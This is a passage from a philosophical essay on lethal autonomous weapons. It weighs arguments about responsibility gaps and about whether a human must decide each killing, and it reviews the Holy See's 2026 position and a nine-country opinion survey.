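By this definition she controls whether a drone that might bomb someone is on patrol, but not whether it bombs these particular soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it would have found another target or none. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible.

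Himmelreich says the commander controls the outcome that the drone is deployed and either some targets are bombed or none are. Taken literally, this covers everything that could happen once she sends the drone, so she controls it just by deciding whether to send it. The risk she creates is what matters. Suppose the drone wrongly bombs surrendering soldiers on one mission in a thousand, and nobody can tell which mission it will be. Sending it on 500 missions raises the chance of this happening at least once from zero to about 39 per cent.

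People are answerable for the risks they take. Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the rescue is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The commander has to explain her decision, and may have to apologise, but she is to blame only if she was negligent or reckless. The same is true of the officer who sent the drone. Whether she is to blame depends on what she knew about its errors, what else she could have used and how important the patrol was.

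This reply works well for a drone that makes a mistake, but less well for Sparrow's own case, where the machine understands the surrender and kills the soldiers deliberately. A commander of human soldiers also runs the risk that one of them will murder prisoners. If she chose and trained them carefully, the murderer is to blame and she may not be. If the murderer is instead a machine that cannot bear blame, someone is answerable for sending it, but perhaps nobody is to blame for the murders. Himmelreich claims only that a lack of control does not produce responsibility gaps, and he sets aside the question of how much the commander has to know.

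### The soldier's share

Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers kill for the ends of a political community and not strictly for their own, and their commanders always share the responsibility. One of his examples is the American firebombing of Japanese cities under General Curtis LeMay. Robert McNamara, who helped to plan it, later said that he and LeMay had been behaving as war criminals, yet Schieman has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers. Putting robots in the bombers probably would not have made LeMay any less responsible.

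For killings that nobody ordered, Schieman argues that a weapon without moral understanding is a tool, so whoever authorises it must know its limits and use it only where it can work within them. His precedent is Captor, an American naval mine of the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Like every such system, it had an error rate. The navy was responsible for placing it where a mistake was unlikely to sink a civilian ship, and for using it only with a good reason to sink submarines.

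Schieman admits that this will be harder with machines that seem to understand morality better than they do, since a commander may find it very hard to identify their limits. When Sparrow objects that blaming her would be unfair, Schieman is inclined to answer "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. That is a reasonable view of a commander's duties, but it doesn't justify blaming an officer who fulfilled them all.

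When a machine replaces a soldier, the soldier's share of the blame does not have to pass to someone else, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide. If a general orders a murder and a robot carries it out instead of a pilot, there is one murderer instead of two, and no blame is left over. There is a gap in blame only if nobody at all was at fault.

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that people are jointly responsible for such weapons. This seems right for the killings they intend, since designers, officials and commanders must all cooperate before a weapon can kill anyone. It is less clear that they are jointly to blame for a killing that none of them wanted. If the aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, the people who designed, approved and deployed it deserve blame only if at least some of them were careless or accepted too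 great a risk.

### Whether the machine makes sense

Michael Robillard thinks that Sparrow's problem comes from a confused picture of the machine. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that it is incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. He says the weapon may be a social institution in physical form, in which case we should treat its killings like any other problem of collective action. Or it may be a genuine agent, which can bear responsibility and also has rights or interests of its own. He concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us", in the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

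Child soldiers are a problem for this view. A ten-year-old with a rifle decides whether to shoot but is not fully responsible for shooting. Animals also seem to act without being morally responsible. Himmelreich calls such agents "merely minimal agents" and assumes that autonomous weapons are among them, so Sparrow's grey area does not look incoherent.

Robillard is more convincing about where the weapon's decisions come from. A child has a character that his commander did not give him, but people chose the weapon's objectives, the data it learned from and the tests it had to pass. Somebody also chose to give the weapon the ability to acquire values, even if nobody chose the ones it ended up with.

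### A fair distribution of risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, has abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and he is undoubtedly responsible for the people they killed. Simpson and Müller think he is responsible partly because he wanted the killings, but also because it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is nearly but not quite competent to use it. Giving a learner the keys to a car and letting him drive off alone is negligent in the same way. They would say the same about those who deploy a nearly autonomous robot.

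They do think that robots can leave a gap in blame, but for a more ordinary reason. Every engineered system ought to meet a certain degree of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If an engineer puts too much sand in the concrete and a bridge collapses, he is to blame. If he builds it properly and it falls after rain expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. For some products, we have to look at many uses to tell whether they meet their tolerance level. Suppose it is acceptable for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. A single hallucinating patient does not show that the manufacturer did anything wrong, though it may still owe him compensation.

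A robot might similarly meet its standard and still attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. If nobody could have built a better one, and using it was otherwise justified, nobody would be to blame for the civilians it killed. Simpson and Müller therefore think Sparrow should instead ask whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

The obvious objection is that robots protect one side's soldiers at the expense of the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller respond by comparing policies for a population of 20 million.

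| Policy | Risk of death to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of everyone else. Policy G makes everyone safer, although some gain more than others. H would be fairer than G if it were available. Simpson and Müller think that robots could be like G, because they remove the risk to one side's soldiers and can reduce, but not remove, the risk to enemy civilians. They require that robots put those civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the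 technology allows.

The comparison with an all-human army assumes that the same war would happen either way. If governments go to war more readily when they have no soldiers to lose, civilians could be in more danger overall even if each attack is safer. A fair comparison would have to include any extra wars.

Sparrow's view has an uncomfortable consequence too. Human soldiers also murder prisoners. If robots did so less often, prisoners would have good reason to prefer being captured by robots, but Sparrow's view implies that they should accept a greater risk of being murdered so that someone could be tried for it. He could reply that soldiers behave partly because they fear punishment. But threatening to punish the people who certify and deploy an army's robots could also make the army behave.

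Simpson and Müller accept that the civilians have a complaint. They use Judith Thomson's distinction between violating a right, which is wrong, and infringing it, which may be permissible. A civilian killed by a robot that met its standard has had her right to life infringed, and this leaves a moral remainder. In a responsibility gap of this kind, nobody is to blame for the death, but whoever set the standard is still answerable, and her relatives can demand an explanation of why it allowed deaths like hers.

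### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for what the robots do. They propose that a senior figure, such as a president or a general, accept this responsibility in advance, an arrangement they call a "blank check". Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, in exchange for its prestige. Her agreement would make the office-holder responsible for a killing even if she hadn't caused it. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but they think that informed consent makes it fair. They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions as part of the job.

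Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse the weapons, and part of the scheme's appeal is that it might keep them from being used. A president who expects punishment has a strong reason to find out how the robots behave before she sends them anywhere, and if nobody is willing to sign, nobody should deploy them. A cynic could object that after each atrocity a new volunteer would come forward and the killing would start again. Champagne and Tonkens answer that people would learn from what had happened to the previous volunteer.

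It is doubtful that a signature can make anyone blameworthy. A father who guarantees his daughter's loan owes the bank money if she defaults, even though he borrowed nothing. But if he signed a promise to take the blame for any murder she committed, he would not become a murderer, and a court that imprisoned him would be punishing the wrong person, even though he had agreed to it. Champagne and Tonkens reply to a similar objection that blame doesn't have to depend on having caused the act. Without some causal connection, though, it is hard to say what the president would be to blame for. She may well deserve blame for sending out weapons she knew to be dangerous, but she would deserve it whether or not she had signed anything.

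The philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects the blank check and suggests that people take on answerability, before or after the harm, instead of liability to blame and punishment. An officer who made herself answerable for the dead soldiers would have to explain to their families how the army came to use the weapon, apologise, and help repair what she could. She could do this without pretending to have committed murder. But she might not be able to explain why the machine bombed them, which may be what the families most want to know.

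Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call accepting moral responsibility for a weapon's unforeseen effects a "moral gambit", because the person who accepts it is hoping that no such effects will occur. They think people can take this gamble with non-lethal autonomous weapons but not, for the time being, with lethal ones. The distinction makes sense because the officer who took the gamble can put right most of the damage if a machine jams the wrong radio, but if it kills people who have surrendered, they bear most of the loss without having agreed to the risk.

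### Punishing machines and institutions

Some people would prefer to punish the robot. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* starts from the idea that guilt helps people correct their mistakes. When others blame us, we feel guilty, which leads us to change how we think about similar situations. Robots will make mistakes too, so they will need an internal state that prompts them to revise their picture of the world. The essay calls this state "machine guilt", and punishment might be a useful way to trigger it.

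Sparrow, Schieman, and Champagne and Tonkens all deny that such machines deserve blame, mainly because they cannot suffer or understand what they have done. If engineers change a robot's software so that it never bombs prisoners again, the change is worthwhile, but it looks more like a repair than a punishment. Champagne and Tonkens add that it does nothing about the original killing. Human guilt also involves recognising that one owes something to the people one has wronged, and a robot could correct its errors without any such recognition. There is a practical danger that an army could publicly destroy the robot and change nothing about how it buys and tests the next one.

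Institutions are better candidates for responsibility than machines. A company, like a robot, can't feel pain, but Champagne and Tonkens point out that a fine works because it affects people who stand to lose money. A robot has no shareholders who would bear the loss. Some theorists of international politics go further and regard states and other institutions as moral agents themselves. A defence ministry can gather evidence, adopt a policy for reasons and change it when the reasons turn out to be bad. It can also apologise and pay compensation long after the officials involved have retired. Present machines, including the armed sentry robots tested on the border between North and South Korea, can't bear duties or blame in this way.

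If a ministry divides the work on a weapon among so many people that none of them is at fault, the ministry itself might still be responsible for letting this happen. The victim's relatives could then demand an explanation from the ministry. But a careless official should not be able to use the ministry's responsibility to escape blame, which was Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation.

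### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that responsibility gaps are unavoidable in some groups of humans and machines. Their theorem applies to groups that contain a feedback loop with at least one human and one machine in it. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the members:

1. *Causation.* Nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they had no causal effect on.
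2. *Foresight.* Nobody's share is greater than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
3. *A minimum share.* At least one member's share is above some fixed minimum.
4. *Completeness.* The shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it does something its human supervisor would not approve of, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest such product for any machine in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the loop's outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). When Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, so the shares cannot cover all of the responsibility.

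Suppose a commander directs an attack drone, a scout drone reports the results to her, and she changes her instructions in response. The loop has three members, so the threshold is 2/3. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility for the deaths. The total is then at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth that belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that more audits or oversight boards would help only by making the drones less autonomous.

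The proof depends on the assumption that shares of responsibility add up to a fixed total. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend this completeness condition partly by citing courts that hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a harm. But if two people are each liable for the whole, their shares add up to 2 rather than 1, so the practice is evidence against the condition.

The foresight condition is even harder to accept. Foresight does matter to blame, but someone who foresees a serious risk and has no good reason to take it can be fully to blame for the result. Suppose an officer puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a prisoner and pulls the trigger. If the prisoner dies, the condition implies that the officer bears at most a sixth of the responsibility, because the chance of killing him was one in six. It also implies that a commander who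 knowingly sends out a drone with a one per cent chance of massacring prisoners bears at most a hundredth of the responsibility for a massacre.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also allow machines to bear shares of responsibility. If machines can't, the commander is the only member of the loop who can, and her share is at most 1 − Λ. Any autonomy would then leave a gap, even if the drones did almost exactly what she wanted. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a complete division is always possible below the threshold, but their proof assumes what they needed to show, that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1.

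The theorem also assumes that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed and that the feedback settles into a single stable state. These assumptions fit weapons poorly, because in combat units lose contact with each other and the enemy adapts to what they do. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they say this checks only whether their model is consistent. Their worked examples come from medicine, finance and government. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

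The theorem does not apply to a commander who launches an aircraft and then has no further contact with it, because there is no feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility in one-way systems can always be fully assigned, however autonomous the machines are. A commander could therefore close a responsibility gap by switching off her radio, although she would then be unable to stop the aircraft from bombing the soldiers.

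## Must a human decide to kill even if someone would be responsible anyway?

Some people would object to a killing by a machine even if they knew exactly who was responsible for it. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls this "a moral line" and denies that morally serious people can agree to disagree about it. The UN Secretary-General has used the same phrase.

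We can test this conviction with a case in which responsibility is not in doubt. Suppose a colonel is defending a town from enemy soldiers who are crossing a wooded valley at night to attack it. She sends an autonomous aircraft over the valley for two hours, programmed to attack armed soldiers moving towards the town. She knows from test results that it makes fewer mistakes than her pilots. She will have to answer for every death, and a court will punish her if she has been careless. The aircraft correctly identifies an enemy soldier and kills him without hurting anyone else. If this wrongs him, it must be because no human being decided that he in particular should die.

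The colonel could have shelled the valley instead. Neither she nor her gunners would have known which soldiers the shells would kill, yet few people think this makes artillery wrong. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have found it especially hard to say how autonomous weapons differ morally from the long-distance weapons armies already use.

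| Weapon | What a person decides | What settles who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | To shoot this soldier | Her aim |
| Artillery | To shell this part of the valley now | Who is standing there |
| Mine | To mine this path | Who treads on it, perhaps years later |
| Cruise missile with a list of targets | To attack places on the list | Which place the missile strikes, and who is there |
| Autonomous aircraft | To attack soldiers of a certain description for two hours | Who fits the description, according to its sensors |

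An objection to the aircraft that applies equally to artillery could still be sound, but anyone who accepts it would have to reject artillery too.

### The authority to kill

One argument for requiring a human decision is about authority. A general can authorise a captain to use lethal force because the captain can take on the duties that come with it, such as weighing the evidence and refusing an unlawful order. A machine can't have duties, so nobody can legitimately give it this authority. A human must therefore make an informed and considered decision each time an army uses lethal force. Having a badly trained person press a button would not be enough.

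The argument assumes that the colonel gives the aircraft some authority, which several writers deny. Renic and Schwarz cite two of them in *Crimes of Dispassion*. Deane Baker objects to the idea that anyone cedes a decision to the machine, and Heller says such weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". On this view, the colonel decided to kill whoever fitted her description, and the aircraft carried out her decision.

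People often choose someone or something by description. A woman can leave her house to whichever grandchild first qualifies as a doctor, and she has then decided who gets it even though she doesn't know who it will be. But if she leaves it to the most deserving grandchild, somebody else has to decide who that is. Military orders vary in the same way. "Attack tanks on this road" leaves little to decide, but "Attack soldiers who are not trying to surrender" requires someone or something to judge whether a man crawling with one hand raised is trying to surrender.

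The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks people can do the interpreting beforehand. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, he argues that these weapons extend human decision-making, and that they need no moral judgement of their own if they can reliably apply judgements humans have already made about surrender or acceptable harm. He says it is an empirical question whether they can. Renic and Schwarz reply that engineers train these systems and do not merely program them. The aircraft may therefore classify the crawling man by a standard that nobody wrote down.

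The comparison with artillery doesn't defeat this version of the argument, since a shell doesn't interpret orders. But the argument only applies to weapons whose orders leave a lot to interpretation. It also needs a reason why a machine may never do the interpreting, even if the machine is more accurate than a soldier. A hospital can let a machine determine whether donated blood is infected without giving it any authority over patients. If killing is different, the reason presumably involves what we owe the person who dies.

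### Dignity

The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns argued that "death by algorithm" violates human dignity. The victim has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy", as Renic and Schwarz quote him. He also argued that dignity entitles each person to be treated according to their own full merits, and that a machine does not understand the importance of life. Finally, he thought someone should consider the particular case and "sign off" on the conclusion that force is necessary.

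A soldier under shellfire can't appeal to anyone's humanity either, and the gunners don't assess him as an individual. Armies ordinarily attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, so a right to individual assessment would rule out most killing in war. Such a right makes much more sense in policing, where an officer may shoot a person only because of what that person is doing.

The demand that someone approve the particular case is more defensible. When the colonel orders a barrage, she has judged that the soldiers crossing the valley must be stopped tonight, whereas someone who lays a mine makes no such judgement about the person who treads on it years later. An autonomous aircraft could resemble either the barrage or the mine. If it patrols one valley for two hours, the colonel's judgement will probably still be sound when it attacks, but if it patrols a whole province for a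 month, the war may have changed and her reasons may no longer hold. So there is a good case for requiring a human judgement that is specific and recent enough to apply to the killing. This requirement would rule out long-lived mines and some autonomous weapons, but allow the colonel's two-hour patrol.

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks the complaint about understanding depends on an unstated premise about consciousness. He imagines a sophisticated machine that tries hard to avoid killing, even when that means its own destruction, and so takes more account of human life than an exhausted soldier might. If being killed by it still offends the victim's dignity, Haiden suggests, that must be because the machine isn't conscious and so cannot feel the weight of its decision. He finds that the most prominent arguments fail to show that such a killing necessarily violates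 dignity.

There is no obvious reason why the dignity of the person killed should depend on what the killer could feel. In a German case that Haiden mentions, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the armed forces could not shoot down a passenger aircraft seized by terrorists, because the state would be using the people on board as a means of protecting others. The ruling suggests that dignity depends on something else, since the order would have violated the passengers' dignity even if a minister had thought carefully about each of them before giving it. A human decision is therefore not enough to respect dignity, and Heyns needs a separate argument that it is always necessary.

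Prisoners have good reason to prefer whichever captor is less likely to kill them, which is as much a problem for Heyns as it was for Sparrow. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers try to surrender, and that human troops would mistakenly shoot 20 of them while autonomous weapons would shoot 5. A defender of Heyns could answer that people sometimes want things that violate their dignity, and that consent does not make slavery acceptable. But slavery does terrible things to the slave, whereas these soldiers would only be accepting a better chance of staying alive. Fifteen more deaths is a lot to accept to avoid the indignity. It could still be true that a human must decide to kill, since a way of killing can be wrong and still be the least bad one available, but the example makes an absolute ban much harder to defend on grounds of dignity alone.

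### The right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that autonomous weapons are objectionable because they cannot act for the right reasons. Skerker and colleagues trace this concern to Augustine's demand, which Aquinas later took up, that soldiers have a just intention. On the most plausible views, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. The colonel's aircraft has no beliefs or desires, so it can't kill the soldier for the right reason.

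Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine, which can't kill someone for the right reason, can't kill him for a wrong one either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, anyone who cared about motives would have grounds to welcome machines that had no motives.

The argument also assumes that the weapon itself must have the reason for killing, which nobody requires of a shell. The colonel has a reason to kill the soldier, because he is about to attack the town, and her reason seems to apply whether she sends a shell or an aircraft. The argument therefore doesn't distinguish the aircraft from artillery, unless the aircraft has so much of a mind that we can no longer treat it as her weapon. It would then be like the machine in Sparrow's 2007 argument, whose killings might leave nobody responsible.

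### What soldiers have agreed to

Skerker and colleagues offer a different explanation of why these weapons seem wrong. They accept the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, and they model it as a contract. Each volunteer gives up his right not to be attacked directly by enemies, and gains permission to attack them. But he gives up this right only to agents who can reason morally and who understand the value of human life. Machines cannot do this because they have no projects of their own and no sense of their own mortality. Nobody can transfer a permission to something that cannot hold it, so a colonel who sends a machine breaks the contract and disrespects the soldiers it attacks.

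The contract distinguishes the aircraft from artillery if the aircraft does the targeting. Gunners can hold the permission to kill and exercise it by firing a shell. But Baker would say that the colonel exercises her permission in the same way, so the disagreement about who decides comes up again.

It's also unclear why soldiers would agree to these terms. If they were negotiating a contract, they might well insist on whichever weapon was least likely to kill them after they surrendered. Skerker and colleagues could answer that they are describing how soldiers already understand their profession. But then their claim needs evidence about how soldiers see it, and the wrong would disappear if soldiers came to accept different terms. Skerker and colleagues also leave aside the more complicated case of conscripts, who never agreed to anything.

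McMahan would reject the contract. If the soldier in the valley lost his right to life by joining an unjust invasion, he didn't hand it over to anyone, so he can't complain that the wrong sort of agent received it. Skerker and colleagues accept that they won't persuade such critics. They aim to explain an aversion many people feel, and they take no position on whether it should outweigh the good autonomous weapons might do.

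### Respect

In a later paper in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2016), Sparrow assumes, as we have, that the commander is the one who kills. He argues that a sufficiently autonomous weapon may still put her in the wrong moral relation to the people who die. Following Nagel, he holds that even enemies in war owe each other a certain kind of respect. An attacker must direct her violence at the target as a person and acknowledge what about him makes him a legitimate target. Sparrow thinks that when a machine picks the target, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

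Skerker and colleagues think this gives the machine too much importance. The machine could come between the colonel and the soldier only if it were a full moral agent, and then it could acknowledge the soldier itself. They also dispute Sparrow's view that such weapons are evil in themselves, like poison gas. Gas causes gratuitous suffering, but the aircraft might kill the soldier as quickly and painlessly as any other weapon.

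Sparrow's best answer is that respect depends partly on convention. He asks what attitude to our enemies we would express by sending robots to kill them. Conventions can make an act insulting even if it causes no additional harm. Leaving a body unburied is a grave insult in some societies and an ordinary funeral rite in others, and someone who knows the local custom can't excuse the insult by saying that the dead feel nothing. Similarly, sending a robot might express contempt for the enemy even though firing artillery does not.

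The argument withstands the comparison with artillery, but only by making the wrong depend on conventions that may change. Sparrow accepts this. He thinks we might stop seeing anything disrespectful in sending a robot to kill, or might make refusing to send one part of what it means to be an ethical soldier, and he hopes we do the second. That gives people a reason to establish a convention against sending robots to kill, but it doesn't show that the colonel has already broken one.

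Sparrow also compares using autonomous weapons to firebombing an enemy kindergarten, which he says would be wrong even if it shortened the war and saved lives. This is a good reply to someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters. But the children have a right not to be attacked at all, while the colonel may kill the soldier in the valley. So even if the firebombing is wrong, it doesn't follow that she may not kill him with a machine.

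### Killing by system

Renic and Schwarz note that some of the worst violence of modern times, including colonial wars and genocide, has been systematic and dispassionate. The perpetrators sorted people into categories, killed them on that basis, and spread responsibility so widely that nobody felt much of it. In the Second Boer War, the British under Kitchener organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of dead, wounded and captured. Renic and Schwarz think killing with autonomous weapons always has some of this character, because the machine reduces a person to data that match a profile, and the people who operate it gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves.

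Some atrocities come from rage, but others are committed by calm people following a procedure. The fact that machines feel no anger or fear therefore does not by itself show that they will behave better than soldiers. Renic and Schwarz quote Jonathan Glover, who wrote that cold violence "should disturb us far more than the beast of rage in man".

Human beings made the decisions in Kitchener's drives and in the genocides. Having a person decide each killing evidently does not protect against systematic cruelty if that person has learned to think in categories. Artillery can also be systematic, and Renic and Schwarz accept that not all systematic warfare is wrong. They object to an intensified kind in which calculation and classification become paramount. They are partly worried about what the weapons do to the people who use them, which depends on how armies actually behave.

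It therefore has less force against the colonel, who we are assuming has thought carefully about what she is doing. Renic and Schwarz would object to that assumption, since they accuse the weapons' defenders of imagining ideal systems and ignoring the armies most likely to use them. That is a fair complaint about policy. If commanders with these weapons usually became careless about whom they killed, we might want a rule that a human must decide every killing, even if an exceptional commander could do without it.

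### The position of the Holy See

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in international affairs, combines several of these arguments. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV opposes delegating the decision to use lethal force, and holds that moral judgement involves conscience and "cannot be reduced to calculation". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) and the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, a summary by the American bishops, quote the encyclical's main points on weapons.

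On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told participants in a Vatican meeting that certain decisions must never be delegated to artificial intelligence, according to El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026). He urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. They met from 16 to 20 November to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the Holy See put its case to the conference in a position paper dated 19 November.

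The paper's main argument rests on a view of human nature. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* quotes its claim that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and "recognizing others as people". Because a decision about life and death is irreversible, the Holy See thinks nobody should entrust it to a machine. RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish account of the paper, also reports a legal argument. The Holy See considers compliance with humanitarian law indispensable but insufficient, because it doesn't settle whether armies may delegate lethal force at all. The paper appeals to the Martens clause, under which conduct that no treaty expressly forbids may still violate the dictates of public conscience. It also argues that rules such as proportionality require good faith and prudence, which it regards as uniquely human virtues.

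The Holy See clearly accepts the human-decision claim and something close to the no-transfer claim. The paper denies that anyone can transfer responsibility to "the machine" and holds those who design, train, authorise and use the weapons answerable for them. This is in slight tension with what the Holy See's representative, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, told the Conference on Disarmament in February. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026), Pacho said that "the burden of responsibility" disappears when autonomous weapons become the combatants. Perhaps he meant that people stop feeling the burden, which would be consistent with their still having it.

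A more serious difficulty comes from a remark in Leo's October address. UNN's *"Machines are tools": Pope Leo calls for AI disarmament* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Machines are tools, not persons". He was warning against giving AI systems rights or legal personality, which he thinks could hide human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. But if the aircraft is only a tool, it is natural to agree with Baker that the colonel makes the decision to kill. The Pope could reply that she still decides too little, since she approves a description and leaves its application to a calculation. He would then be accepting that she makes a decision and objecting only to its quality, and his objection would be weaker against a short patrol over a single valley.

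The Holy See is more consistent about mines than most critics of autonomous weapons, because it condemns mines too. The Holy See Mission (2025) told a UN meeting in New York in October 2025 that anti-personnel landmines were incompatible with humanity and international law, and that the same concern applied to every weapon without meaningful human control. Its reason was that anyone can set off a mine, especially an innocent civilian. This is a strong objection to a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians, but it wouldn't apply to one that could do so reliably.

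### Opinion in nine countries

If the Martens clause refers to the public conscience, public opinion matters. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed an online survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each set the system acted with increasing independence.

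| Role of the system | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Makes suggestions during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests options for attack |
| Acts without a human | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

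In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses higher and the system that destroys enemy units by itself lowest. But that system's average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In the other eight countries, the average was mildly favourable or roughly neutral.

Jungherr and colleagues also measured objections in principle by asking respondents how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The table gives standardised effects, so that readers can compare how strongly each attitude predicts support. A negative number means that people who held the attitude more strongly were less supportive, and the ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

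| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 (0.60 to 0.66) | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.78) |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.15) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Objection in principle to lethal autonomy | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | −0.17 (−0.21 to −0.13) |

Objecting in principle made almost no difference to people's views of military AI in general. It lowered support for the autonomous lethal system, but optimism about AI mattered about four times as much. People more willing to use military force were also more favourable to the six uses. Each additional point on that scale went with 0.17 points more support, compared with 0.45 for each point of optimism. Surprisingly, people who thought AI was riskier were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as dangerous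 but necessary because other countries are developing it.

The figures for the autonomous lethal system come from a follow-up analysis that Jungherr and colleagues had not preregistered. They also note that the question described a defence system, and that people would probably have objected more to an offensive one. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have had more reason to think about such weapons.

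No survey can show that a human must make the decision to kill. Large majorities have been wrong about slavery, and people who have thought about a question for only a minute may not have noticed that artillery raises it too. Sparrow has cited public hostility to killer robots to support his view, and Skerker and colleagues reasonably reply that such data need critical scrutiny before anyone treats them as decisive.

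If Heyns is right that dignity requires a human decision, he would be right even if nobody agreed with him. But public opinion matters to Sparrow's argument from convention, because what it means to send a robot to kill someone depends partly on what people take it to mean. The survey supports his argument only modestly. People in all nine countries like autonomous killing least, but most of these publics do not seem to regard it as completely unacceptable, the way they might regard poison gas.

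The survey also doesn't show why people dislike it. A respondent who rated the autonomous system low might have worried about mistakes, or about nobody being responsible for them, but had no objection to the colonel's aircraft. To find out, researchers could describe two weapons with the same error rate and the same officer answerable for every death, and vary only whether a person or a machine picks the target. They could also ask soldiers, since Skerker and colleagues' contract depends on what soldiers think they have agreed to.

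## Would it be good for machines to take over choices that leave people guilty?

A doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. She gives it to the younger patient, and years later she still thinks about the older one. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway, argues that machines should sometimes make choices like this, and that we should not then look for a person to hold responsible. He thinks some responsibility gaps would be good for us, while most writers on the subject want to close them or show that they don't exist.

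His examples are triage, public spending and car crashes, and he brings up war only when he mentions Sparrow. But if a machine could spare the doctor her guilt, it might do the same for a commander whose justified attack kills a family, or for the pilot who would otherwise have to carry it out.

### Danaher's argument

For Danaher, a choice is tragic when moral obligations conflict, they can't be reconciled, and whoever chooses has to sacrifice one of them. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. If a man believes he got married on a Friday and then sees that his marriage certificate is dated Saturday, he gives up the first belief completely. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at New York University, and he goes to Aruba, he may still wish he were in New York. Similarly, the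 doctor's obligation to the older patient doesn't disappear when she decides to save the younger one, so her choice leaves a moral remainder.

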